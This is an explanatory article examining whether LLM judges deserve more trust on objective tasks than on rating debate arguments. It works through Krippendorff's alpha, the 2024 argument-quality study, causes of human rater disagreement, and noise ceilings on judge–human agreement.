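# Can LLM judges be trusted more on objective tasks than on rating arguments?

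## Where does the claim come from, and what does it say?

An LLM judge is a large language model used to score a text or pick the better of two. The text may be a summary, a chatbot's answer, an essay or a computer program, and the judge usually returns a rating with a few sentences of explanation. The method has spread quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* The share of papers using an LLM judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the same period, and only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge's ratings against human ones.

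Such a check measures judge–human agreement, meaning how often or how strongly the judge's ratings match people's ratings of the same items. People also differ among themselves, so researchers usually report human–human agreement, which many papers call inter-annotator agreement, alongside it. Human–human agreement is high on some tasks and very low on others. One might therefore expect an LLM judge to deserve more trust on an objective task, meaning one where each item has a correct judgment that does not depend on the rater's values or taste.

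Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) make a version of this claim in the limitations section of *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* They had two language models rate the quality of short debate arguments, which people agree on rather little. They suggest that this task might be a "worst-case scenario for LLMs", and that results on less subjective tasks should be comparable or better. They call this a hypothesis and ask for more experiments. Almost everything in the study depends on one statistic, which needs explaining first.

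### Krippendorff's α

The obvious way to measure agreement is to count how often two raters give the same rating. The trouble is that two raters who both answer "no" most of the time will match often even if neither has looked at the items. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, corrects for this with the formula

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement that one observes and Dₑ is the disagreement that one would expect if chance alone had matched ratings to items.

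Krippendorff's smallest example has two raters, Meg and Owen, who each give ten items a 0 or a 1. They differ on four items, so the observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 0.4. Together they gave fourteen 0s and six 1s. If you draw two of these twenty ratings at random, the chance that they differ is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. This is the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ. Then α = 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095, which means that Meg and Owen's agreement is only slightly better than chance even though they match on 60% of the items.

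The same formula works for any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. On an ordered scale, it also weights disagreements by size, so "low" against "high" counts as a larger disagreement than "low" against "medium". An α of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and a value below 0 means the raters disagree systematically. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an α of at least 0.8, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard data below 0.667. No group of people in the argument study comes close to those thresholds.

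### The arguments and their first ratings

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues define an argument as a claim on a controversial topic together with premises that support it. They took their criteria for a good argument from *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017), which surveys theories of argument quality from Aristotle onwards and arranges them into a taxonomy of fifteen dimensions. These are overall quality and three main dimensions with their sub-dimensions.

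| Main dimension | What it asks | Sub-dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Do acceptable and relevant premises give enough reason to draw the conclusion? | Local acceptability, local relevance, local sufficiency |
| Effectiveness | Does the text persuade its audience? | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Reasonableness | Does the text help to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept? | Global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency |

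"Local" here refers to the premises and how they bear on the conclusion, and "global" refers to the text's role in the wider debate. An argument has global sufficiency, for instance, if it rebuts the counterarguments one could anticipate.

Wachsmuth and colleagues then built a collection of rated arguments, the Dagstuhl-15512 ArgQuality corpus. They took 320 texts from a debate portal: sixteen issues, such as whether to ban plastic water bottles, with ten texts for each side. In a pilot on other material, seven of the researchers rated twenty comments, and their α did not exceed 0.22 on any dimension. After that they rewrote the guidelines at some length, and three of the seven rated the whole corpus from 1 (low) to 3 (high). (Wachsmuth and colleagues say that they chose the three by availability. The 2024 study describes the choice as one by agreement in the pilot, which would make the experts'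 later agreement look less representative than it is.)

The analysis covers the 304 of 320 texts that all three experts judged to be arguments. The share of these texts to which all three gave the same score ranged from 17.4% for appropriateness to 44.7% for global sufficiency. At least two of the three agreed on 87.5% to 98% of the texts, but three people choosing at random among three scores would produce such a majority 78% of the time. In one case of complete disagreement, the experts gave a text in favour of banning water bottles a 3, a 2 and a 1 for effectiveness.

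### The 2024 experiment

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues added ratings from two more groups to the experts' ratings. For the first group, they recruited 108 undergraduates with no background in the field, gave each ten arguments, and rewrote the definitions in plainer words. For example, the expert guidelines explain "local acceptability" in terms of premises worthy of belief, while the students' instructions described it as reasons that "are individually believable: they could be true". Some students did not finish and some rated the wrong arguments, so only 248 arguments received the planned three ratings.

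The second group consisted of two language models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (which the paper calls GPT-3) and Google's PaLM 2. The researchers left out GPT-4 because of its cost. They also tried Meta's Llama 2 but dropped it because the smallest version did not follow the instructions and the middle one produced seemingly random scores. Each of the two remaining models received four kinds of prompt. Two used the experts' definitions and two used the novices' simplified ones. In each pair, one prompt asked only for a score and the other also asked for an explanation. Each request covered one argument and one dimension.

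A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, because it draws its words partly at random. The researchers therefore ran every prompt at least three times and counted each run as a separate annotator. This let them compute α among three runs of one model as they did among three people.

| Raters | Overall α within the group |
|---|---|
| Three experts | 0.40 |
| Three novices per argument | 0.37 |
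| GPT-3.5, three runs | 0.73 to 0.78, depending on the prompt |
| PaLM 2, three runs, score only | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| PaLM 2, three runs, with explanation | 0.76 to 0.78 |

Agreement among the experts on single dimensions ranged from 0.17, for appropriateness and global sufficiency, to 0.45, for reasonableness. Agreement among the novices ranged from 0.27 to 0.43. The novices' overall figure is probably a little too high, because for the 163 arguments with more than three ratings, the researchers kept the three that agreed best. Some arguments had as many as ten raters, according to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of such datasets, which gives 120 possible trios. Agreement among experts and novices together was only 0.25.

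The researchers compared models with people only on arguments that all three experts, or all three novices, had scored the same. The highest α was 0.71, which PaLM 2 reached on appropriateness and on global relevance. Values varied widely with model and prompt, from 0.06 to 0.71 for appropriateness and from 0.08 to 0.62 for credibility. The paper presents most of these values in a chart, but *ConQRet* (2024), a later paper that introduces its own benchmark and also tests LLM judges on the Dagstuhl corpus, lists one set of them for each model. In that list, PaLM 2 averages 0.42 against the experts and GPT-3.5 averages 0.25. For overall quality, the figures are 0.29 and 0.02. On local sufficiency, which is whether the premises suffice for the conclusion, GPT-3.5 has an α of −0.40, so its ratings tended to run opposite to the experts' ratings.

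Mirzakhmedova and colleagues describe the agreement between PaLM 2 and the experts as moderately high. That is fair for PaLM 2 at its best, but generous for an average of 0.42 on arguments that the experts had found easy to agree about.

### From the results to the expectation

The paper's remark about a worst case is two sentences long, and its reasoning is compressed. The full reasoning seems to be as follows.

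1. People who rate the same arguments agree little.
2. Their low agreement shows that the task is subjective and complex.
3. Whatever divides people on a task also makes the task hard for a language model.
4. The models nevertheless did moderately well.
5. Therefore language models should do as well or better on tasks that are less subjective.

The first premise is secure, since every α in the human rows above supports it. The second is well regarded in the field. In *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024) call subjectivity "a constitutive feature of argument quality" and say that it often limits agreement between annotators. Their example, from a debate about censoring *Huckleberry Finn*, is the claim that Twain captured the everyday English of the American Midwest. Everyone can see that the claim is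 relevant, but how effective it seems may depend on the reader. Low agreement can also have other causes, and the 2017 researchers partly blamed overly simple guidelines for their pilot's poor result.

The third premise appears nowhere in the paper, but without it nothing connects disagreement among human raters to difficulty for a model. It is a strong claim, because calling argument rating a worst case means that no other task would turn out worse, and this requires human disagreement to track model difficulty across tasks in general. A language model could conceivably fail a task on which trained people agree almost perfectly, or predict the majority view quite well on one where people disagree.

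A second gap lies between premise 2 and the conclusion. Premise 2 is about both subjectivity and complexity, but the conclusion is only about tasks that are less subjective. A less subjective task can be more complex. For example, whether a forty-page proof is valid is not a matter of taste, but checking it is harder than rating a paragraph about water bottles. The conclusion follows only if complexity stays the same or falls as subjectivity falls, and the study gives no reason to think that it does.

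"Better results" is also ambiguous. In absolute terms, it means higher judge–human agreement (or higher judge accuracy, where there are correct answers). In relative terms, it means a higher ratio of judge–human agreement to human–human agreement on the same task. Suppose a judge agrees with people at 0.35 on a task where people agree with each other at 0.40, and at 0.60 on a task where people agree at 0.90. The judge does much better on the second task in absolute terms but worse in relative terms, falling from 88% of the human level to 67%. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues do not say which comparison they mean, and their hypothesis could be true on one and false on the other.

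### How well does the experiment support it?

The experiment was supposed to establish the fourth premise, but the choice of arguments for the model–human comparison undermines it. If argument rating is hard because people disagree about arguments, then the hard cases are the arguments they disagree on, and the researchers removed those. Of 304 arguments, 53 remained for appropriateness and 66 for global relevance. These are the two smallest subsets among the experts' ratings, and they are where α peaked, at 0.71. That figure therefore describes how PaLM 2 did on the roughly one-sixth or one-fifth of the corpus that had provoked no disagreement.

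The researchers made this restriction because runs of one model vary much less than people do, and they wanted to keep that difference in variance out of the comparison. As a result, the comparison no longer measures performance in the supposed worst case. If anything, it measures performance on the least contested items of a contested task, where GPT-3.5 still averaged 0.25.

The restriction also makes some of the low values hard to interpret. Of the 304 arguments, 231 received a majority score of "low" for global sufficiency and only one received "high", so the unanimous cases on this dimension must be nearly all "low". When almost every rating is the same, expected disagreement is tiny, and a few different ratings can push α to zero or below. This may partly explain GPT-3.5's −0.27 on global sufficiency, though it would be rash to assume it explains the whole value.

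PaLM 2, the better of the two models, also gave no rating in 4,972 cases, about 23% of the total, mostly because Google's content policies blocked arguments that were offensive or dealt with graphic topics such as pornography. Its results therefore leave out much of the most heated material. GPT-3.5 gave no rating in about 1% of cases.

The paper does not directly report judge–human agreement on the whole corpus, but another of its experiments allows an estimate. The researchers added model runs, one at a time, to the three experts' ratings and recomputed α for the enlarged pool. One run of PaLM 2 lowered α from 0.40 to 0.37, but three runs raised it to 0.44 and five to 0.50. From this they concluded that language models can significantly improve the agreement of human annotators.

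The rise is close to a matter of arithmetic. As long as all raters use the scale in similar proportions, α for a pool is roughly the average of α over all the pairs of raters in it. Three experts form three pairs. Adding *k* runs of a model creates 3*k* pairs of an expert with a run, and *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs of one run with another. If *h* stands for the agreement between expert and model and *m* for the agreement between runs of the model, then

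α ≈ [3 × 0.40 + 3*k* × *h* + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 × *m*] / [(*k* + 3)(*k* + 2)/2]

A single run has no other run to pair with, so the first step determines *h*. This gives 0.34 for PaLM 2 and 0.20 for GPT-3.5 with the novices' definitions, where one run lowered the pool's α to 0.30. For *m*, we can use the study's reported agreement between runs, which is 0.78 for PaLM 2 when it explains its scores and 0.76 for GPT-3.5.

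| Runs added to the three experts | PaLM 2, reported | PaLM 2, calculated | GPT-3.5, reported | GPT-3.5, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The calculation reproduces every step even though it holds the agreement between expert and model constant. (The match depends on which runs went into the pool. With the 0.98 that PaLM 2 reached when it gave only scores, the calculated values for that model would be too high from the second run on.) The pool's α rises because a growing number of pairs compare two runs of the same model. GPT-3.5 agreed with the experts at only about 0.20, half as well as they agreed with one another, yet adding five runs of it raised the pool's α above the experts' own. With enough runs, the pool's α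 would approach the model's agreement with itself, regardless of how the experts rated.

The more useful figure is the estimate of 0.34 for PaLM 2 on all the arguments it rated, including contested ones. This is well below the peak of 0.71 but not far below the 0.40 agreement among the experts, so it would count as a decent result on a relative comparison. Calculating the figure directly would be better than estimating it from pooled figures, and should be easy because Mirzakhmedova and colleagues released all the human and model ratings in July 2024.

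For a similar reason, the high agreement between runs is weak evidence. The researchers read it as a sign that models may give more consistent ratings than people, which is fair. But runs of the same model differ only in their random draws, while people judge an argument from different backgrounds, so the runs could agree because they all make the same mistake. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown repeated runs to behave like different annotators, and that the runs' close agreement may count against the idea. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of 21 judge models over about 541,000 judgments, found that high agreement between repeated runs often masks severe position bias, a tendency to favour an answer based on its place in the prompt.

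The experiment contains no task on which people agree well. All the ratings concern the quality of arguments, so the data don't show whether the same models would have done better on a less subjective task, and only the five steps support the hypothesis.

The study's numbers come from outdated models. OpenAI scheduled the version of GPT-3.5 it used for shutdown in September 2024, and Google has replaced PaLM 2. In December 2024, *ConQRet* reported an average α of 0.48 between the experts and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received all fifteen definitions in one prompt. Results from newer models mainly affect premise 4, which is about how well the judges did. Premise 3 is about how human disagreement on a task relates to the task's difficulty for models, and only results from tasks with different levels of human agreement can test it.

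## What does low agreement between people show about a task?

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues treat the low agreement among their raters as a sign that rating arguments is subjective. This inference is often correct, but people also disagree about questions with a clear right answer. How much low agreement shows depends on what "objective" means and on what else could have made the raters disagree.

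### Three meanings of "objective"

People call a task objective when correct judgments exist, when everyone agrees on the judgments, or when someone can check them. Strictly, a task is objective if each item has a correct judgment, even if people disagree about it or nobody can find it. An objective task is also checkable if some procedure, such as running code or comparing with a known answer, can establish the correct judgment.

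How much people agree on a task often doesn't match whether the task has a correct answer. A mathematical proof with a subtle error in one step is invalid whatever anyone thinks of it, but among people without mathematical training, some will call it valid and others invalid, more or less by guesswork. They might also all miss the error and agree perfectly on the wrong judgment. Conversely, almost everyone prefers fresh bread to stale bread, but someone who prefers it stale isn't making a mistake.

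A judgment can also be correct when nobody can check it. If nobody recorded a meeting, no procedure can establish whether a summary of it is accurate, even if everyone who attended agrees that it is. By contrast, reviewers who read a computer program's code may disagree about what it will output, even though they could find out by running it.

### Four causes of low agreement

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) groups the causes of disagreement by whether they lie in the data, the task design or the raters. Four causes matter most when interpreting a low agreement score: differing values or taste, unclear instructions, lack of skill or attention, and rare labels. Of these, only differing values or taste make a task subjective.

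Taste plays a large part when people compare chatbot answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections in which several people had rated the same pairs of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. The researchers reviewed samples of these disagreements by hand and judged that more than 75% had to do with matters such as length, technical level or a vague request. For example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. But errors in the answers also played a part in 14% of the disagreements in one collection and 24% in the other, so some of the disagreement was about something a rater could get wrong.

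Unclear instructions can greatly reduce agreement. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, had three groups of twenty people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with a version of κ, which corrects for chance as α does. The group asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful reached a κ of 0.20. The group given a short definition of hate speech did no better, at 0.15, while the group given detailed guidelines reached 0.78.

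The guidelines changed the question from whether a text is hateful to whether the guidelines count it as hateful, which mostly has an answer. They didn't make hatefulness itself objective. Whether a task is subjective therefore depends on the question and the instructions as well as the texts.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies of generated text often give people vague instructions, asking them to rate a quality without examples or a clear scale. Raters then interpret the quality in different ways. The paper also examines three studies that tested LLM judges on the same well-known collection of summaries. Only one gave the judge the definition of "fluency" that the human raters had used.

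Lack of skill or attention is harder to isolate as a cause of low agreement. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* recalculated α for the overall quality of the Dagstuhl arguments, using every available rater. It was 0.44 for the three experts, 0.23 for the students and 0.14 for crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. All three groups rated the same arguments, so α can't depend on the arguments alone. The experts' higher agreement may come from skill, but they had also developed the taxonomy themselves and may agree partly because they share a background. Agreement within a group also doesn't show that the group rates like experts. The paper found that the students' average ratings bore almost no relation to the experts' averages, while the crowd workers' averages broadly followed them, even though the crowd workers agreed less with each other than the students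 did.

Raters also contradict themselves. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time, which differences in values between people can't explain. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowd workers label excerpts from community conversations by theme. They attributed low to medium agreement in a pilot to the task being subjective and complex. But workers also failed 11.6% of the test questions mixed into the task, on which nearly everyone in the pilot had agreed. Carelessness or misunderstanding seems a more likely reason for those failures than differing values.

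*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a statistical model that separates each rater's personal belief about the correct label from error in expressing that belief. The two are hard to tell apart if each person rates each item only once. Asking the same people again helps, because a stable belief should produce the same answer twice.

Rare labels lower the score in a different way, through the correction for chance. Cohen's κ, the version for two raters, is

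κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two raters mark 100 items as positive or negative and agree on 88 of them.

| | Each marks 50 items positive | Each marks 8 items positive |
|---|---|---|
| Both say positive | 44 | 2 |
| Only one says positive | 12 | 12 |
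| Both say negative | 44 | 86 |
| Observed agreement, pₒ | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Agreement expected by chance, pₑ | 0.50 | 0.853 |
| κ | 0.76 | 0.18 |

When each rater marks only eight items, chance alone would make them agree on 0.08² + 0.92², or about 85%, so 88% agreement is only slightly better than chance. The low κ does reflect a real problem, because the raters share only two of their eight positives, but it isn't evidence that the task is subjective. Even if every item has a correct label, raters who each independently get about 6.4% of the items wrong could produce either column. On average, they will produce the middle column if half of the items are truly positive, and the right-hand column if only about two in a hundred are, because most of the items they mark will then be false alarms.

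Similarly, in the argument corpus, the experts' α was equally low for appropriateness and global sufficiency, although they were unanimous more than twice as often on global sufficiency. Most of their global sufficiency ratings were "low", so chance would have produced much of that unanimity. The same α can therefore come from very different patterns of rating.

### Noticing qualities and weighing them

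People with different tastes may still agree on parts of a judgment. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) define subjectivity as variation in judgments that have no unique correct answer, and point out that disagreement alone does not establish it. They divide a comparison of two texts into perception, where a rater notices how the texts differ (for example, which is clearer or more detailed), and then prioritization, where the rater decides how much each difference matters.

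To study the steps separately, they had 21 language models pick the better answer in each of 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. In separate requests, the models also compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as humor, verbosity and factual accuracy. Each attribute comparison ran twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, and counted only if the model chose the same answer both times. The main analysis leaves out two small models that chose the answer shown second about 80% of the time.

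When two of the remaining 19 judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. For one pair of answers about home workouts, eight judges preferred answer A and eleven preferred answer B. But all 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found A more insightful.

Cao and colleagues then estimated how much each attribute counts for a judge by predicting its choices from its own attribute comparisons:

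Pr(judge picks A) ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here each *d* is 1 if the judge found more of that attribute in A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no consistent verdict. Each *w* is the attribute's weight, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Each judge's weights were similar across separate halves of the data, with a reliability of at least 0.91. Different judges' weights correlated at only 0.61 on average, and they still differed when the researchers fitted every judge's weights to the same attribute comparisons. For instance, one of Google's Gemma models gave empathy more weight than correctness.

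Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed. They agreed on the winner in 57.6% of comparisons and on attributes in 92.8%. The researchers picked these pairs by hand and asked about only two or three attributes for each, so the result shows that people can disagree in this way but not how often they do.

The 85.9% figure covers only the roughly 22% of possible comparisons on which both judges gave a consistent verdict. When only a single reading of each attribute is counted, judges agreed about as often on attributes as on winners (76.5% and 76.7% on matched pairs). If "no clear difference" counts as an answer, they agreed less often on attributes than on winners. So the finding holds for differences plain enough for both judges to notice reliably.

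Some of the remaining disagreement was about facts rather than taste. Judges who chose different winners agreed 96% of the time about which answer was more verbose, but only 66% of the time about which had the more correct final answer and 64% about which was more factually accurate. The last two questions have right answers, so when two judges disagreed on either, at least one was wrong.

In the argument corpus, experts agreed no better about particular qualities than about overall quality. One reason may be that rating dimensions such as credibility and appropriateness already requires evaluation, whereas rating verbosity hardly does. The finding gives little support to the idea that people who rate arguments also differ mainly in how they weigh qualities. If they did, an LLM judge could detect every quality they do and still disagree with many of them about which argument is better. That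 would weaken the assumption that whatever makes people disagree also makes a task hard for a model.

### Should datasets keep the disagreement?

Researchers usually reduce several people's ratings of an item to one label by taking the majority or the average. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue that this throws information away. They had crowd workers mark which medical relation a sentence expresses between two terms. The workers all agreed about a sentence that calls antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. They disagreed about one saying that, when antibiotics were scarce, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. The second sentence implies that antibiotics treat typhus but doesn't quite say so, and the workers' disagreement reflects that vagueness.

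Aroyo and Welty also found that more detailed guidelines removed disagreement without improving the labels. One set told annotators to treat geographic relations as fixed, so they had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in the capital in a sentence about her getting away from it. Aroyo and Welty go too far when they conclude from such cases that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and closely tied to consensus. Their examples concern what a sentence expresses, which people can reasonably read in several ways, and have no bearing on whether antibiotics actually cure typhus.

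*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) takes a more moderate view, accepting that some questions have a single true answer, such as whether a picture contains a bird. Where several labels are plausible, Plank prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" suggests that the views can't all be right. Plank also says that people make errors, and that telling errors apart from plausible variation is an important open challenge.

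In *Is Your Perspective Also My Perspective?* (Romberg, 2022), five coders rated the concreteness of 1,127 argumentative passages from German public consultations on transport. They discussed their differences and revised the guidelines until it became clear that coders who disagreed could each defend their label convincingly. Their final α was 0.46. This is better evidence of subjectivity than a low α alone, because the coders' training and discussions make it less likely that misunderstood instructions caused the disagreement.

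Romberg proposes giving users a combined label and a score for how much the coders differed, so that users know when to rely on their own view. A small language model trained on the combined labels matched them on 88% of the passages that coders mostly agreed on and 63% of the more divisive ones. This gap may not mean that what divides people is also hard for models. The combined label on a divisive passage is an average of conflicting ones, so the model might score lower there even if it understood both kinds of passage equally well.

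The case for a single label is mostly practical. A social media company has to decide whether to remove a post, and a spread of opinions doesn't settle that. Röttger and colleagues argue that such a company should write down one policy and train people to apply it. Outsiders can then read the policy and object to it, and any disagreement between raters points to a mistake or to a gap in the guidelines. If raters give their own views, a careless label looks just like a minority opinion. Representing the range of opinion properly would also take dozens or hundreds of raters per item.

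*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) suggests that researchers should fix disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines and keep disagreement caused by personal beliefs. This is sensible when researchers know the cause, but the labels alone rarely reveal it. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not sort label variation into signal and noise in advance, and notes that it occurs well beyond subjective tasks.

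A single label is appropriate for testing an LLM judge when a fact or a written rule settles the answer, even if the raters were split. Otherwise, scoring against a single label marks the judge wrong whenever it agrees with a reasonable minority. Three ratings per argument, as in the 2024 study, are too few to tell whether a contested argument has a settled answer.

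## How should a judge's agreement with people be read?

Human ratings reflect the raters' shared judgment, but also their individual mistakes and personal taste, and no judge can predict a person's mistakes. Even an ideal judge therefore falls short of perfect agreement, by an amount that depends on the raters. A correlation of 0.6 with human ratings can be the best possible result on one task and a poor one on another.

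### The ceiling set by rater noise

Think of each person's rating as the sum of a part *T* that all the raters share and a part *E* that is peculiar to that person. Suppose that *E* has nothing to do with *T* or with anyone else's *E*, and that it varies equally for everyone. If *T* has variance *t* across the items and *E* has variance *e*, two people's ratings correlate at

r = t / (t + e)

because only *T* moves their ratings in the same direction.

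Suppose a judge's scores equal *T* exactly. Their correlation with one person's scores is the covariance, *t*, divided by the product of the standard deviations, √*t* and √(*t* + *e*), which equals √*r*. If people's scores correlate with each other at 0.36, this judge's scores correlate with any one person's at 0.60, even though the judge measures what people share without error.

Averaging several people's ratings raises the ceiling, because their individual parts partly cancel out. In the mean of *k* raters, the variance of *E* shrinks to *e*/*k*, and the share of the variance that comes from *T* becomes

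t / (t + e/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they lengthen it. With three raters and *r* = 0.36, it gives 1.08/1.72, or about 0.63. The square root of that, about 0.79, is the judge's ceiling against the mean of the three raters, while the same judge's ceiling against one rater is 0.60.

Real judges track *T* imperfectly. If a judge's correlation with *T* is *c*, its correlation with a single person is *c*√*r*, so dividing the measured correlation by √*r* gives *c*. Unlike the measured correlation, *c* doesn't depend on how noisy the raters were. In the argument corpus, the experts' α was 0.40. If we treat α as a correlation, the highest correlation any judge could reach with one expert is √0.40, or about 0.63. PaLM 2's estimated 0.34 is a little over half of that.

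*T* includes any mistake that all the raters make. If they all miss the same error in a proof, finding it lowers a judge's score. *E* includes both carelessness and stable taste. The ceiling is the same either way, but the average of many raters approaches the correct rating if *E* is carelessness, and only the typical opinion if it is taste.

At least some of *E* comes from individual people judging inconsistently. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked whether a judge still prefers the same chatbot answer when the order of the two answers is swapped. They designed the check for LLM judges but also applied it to people, whose inconsistency on complex tasks reached 0.332, or about one comparison in three.

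### The same ceiling in a yes/no task

Suppose that a task has a correct yes/no label for every item, and that raters make their errors independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If one is right with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, they agree on a share

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

of the items. The table applies this to a judge that is right 80% of the time, once with rather unreliable people and once with very reliable ones.

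| | People right 80% of the time | People right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 68% | 96.1% |
| Judge and a person agree | 68% | 78.8% |
| Judge's agreement as a share of the human level | 100% | 82% |
| Judge's error rate | 20% | 20% |
| A flawless judge and a person agree | 80% | 98% |

The judge's agreement with people is almost eleven points higher on the cleaner task, but it is well below the human level there, while on the other task it matches that level. The judge is wrong about one item in five on both tasks.

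If half of the correct labels are "yes", 68% agreement gives a κ of 0.36 and the flawless judge's 80% gives a κ of 0.60, the same numbers as in the correlation example. Actual preference data can be about this noisy. Feng and colleagues cite 66% agreement between people for AlpacaFarm, a project that simulates human feedback on chatbot answers. Under the assumptions above, people who agree on 66% of items are each right about 78% of the time, though "right" may only mean that they share the majority's preference. A judge that always picked the answer the majority prefers would then agree with a single person on about 78% of comparisons.

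Raters' errors are often not independent, since some items are harder than others for everyone. Suppose all raters get the easy half of the items right and 60% of the hard half. Each is right 80% of the time overall, but two of them agree on 76% of items, instead of the 68% expected if their errors were independent. Agreement would be even higher if they tended to choose the same wrong answer. A judge that shares people's mistakes can therefore agree with them more often than its accuracy alone would suggest.

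### Three versions of the expectation

The expectation that LLM judges should do at least as well on less subjective tasks can refer to their absolute agreement with people, to that agreement as a share of the human level, or to whether they make few enough errors for the intended use. In the yes/no example, the expectation holds for absolute agreement but not for relative agreement, and the judge makes as many errors on the cleaner task as on the other one.

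The correlation model shows why the first two measures move in opposite directions. Judge–human correlation is *c*√*r*, so for a judge of fixed skill it rises with human–human correlation, *r*. The relative figure is that correlation divided by *r*, or *c*/√*r*, which falls as *r* rises. A judge with a *c* of 0.8 correlates with a single person at 0.48 if people correlate with each other at 0.36, and at 0.76 if they correlate at 0.90. As a share of the human level, the judge's correlation falls from 133% to 84%.

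A relative figure above 100% is therefore unsurprising. A single person's rating correlates with *T* at √*r*, so 100% means that the judge tracks what people share as well as one person does. On a noisy task, one person tracks it poorly, so the judge can exceed 100% more easily.

An absolute rise on objective tasks is therefore weak support for the expectation, because cleaner ratings would produce one even if the judge were no better. A relative fall is equally weak evidence against it. But if people agree more on one task than on another and the judge's relative figure is also higher there, *c* must be higher too. If people agree more but the judge's absolute figure is lower, *c* must be lower. If the absolute figure rises and the relative one falls, researchers have to estimate *c* or, better, count the judge's errors against known correct answers.

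Whether those errors are few enough depends on the use. A judge that is wrong on 20% of items may still rank two chatbots correctly after a few thousand comparisons if it doesn't favour either, but it would be a poor choice for deciding which individual students pass. Its errors can also distort totals. Suppose it fails 20% of correct answers and passes 20% of incorrect ones. If half of the answers are correct, it will pass 50% of them, but if 90% are correct, it will pass only 74%. A judge that matches human accuracy will have the same problem if people are also wrong on 20% of items.

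### Contested items in the average

A single agreement figure can also combine very different items. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) note that one overall correlation between human and machine labels can hide important discrepancies, and they split the data by how uncertain the human labels are. For instance, a dataset split equally between the two kinds of item in the table above would show judge–human agreement of 73.4% and human–human agreement of 82%. The judge would seem to reach 89% of the human level, but that figure would be wrong for both kinds of item.

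Splitting the data can also mislead if the same few ratings are used both to sort the items and to score the judge. Suppose three people are each right 80% of the time on every item. When they all agree, they are right 98.5% of the time, but when they split two to one, the majority is right only 80% of the time. A judge that is right on 80% of both groups will match the majority on 79% of the unanimous items and 68% of the split ones. This eleven-point gap arises because the majority is wrong more often on split items, not because those items are harder.

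This could explain some of the difference Romberg found between passages whose labels people agreed on and those whose labels divided them. Likewise, by keeping only arguments with unanimous scores, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues gave their models cleaner labels as well as less contested arguments.

### Matched targets

A judge and a person can be compared fairly only if both are scored against the same target. Among people who are right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. A judge of equal skill matches that majority on 73.8% of items, while two people match each other on 68%. Comparing these two match rates makes the judge look better than people, although it is exactly as accurate as each of them. Scoring people against a majority that includes their own vote makes the judge look worse than them. They match that majority 84% of the time, partly because they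 helped to form it.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows that judges can appear to be below or above the human level depending on whether they are compared with single people or with the mean of several. Three people and five LLM judges rated each answer to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. On "task quality", a criterion concerning requirements that a rater can verify, people correlated with each other at 0.474 and judges correlated with single people at 0.418. Against the mean of the three people, the judges' correlation rose to 0.519, which would put them above the human level.

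The formulas above account for the whole rise. Dividing 0.418 by √0.474 gives a *c* of 0.61, and Spearman–Brown then predicts a correlation of 0.519 with the mean of three.

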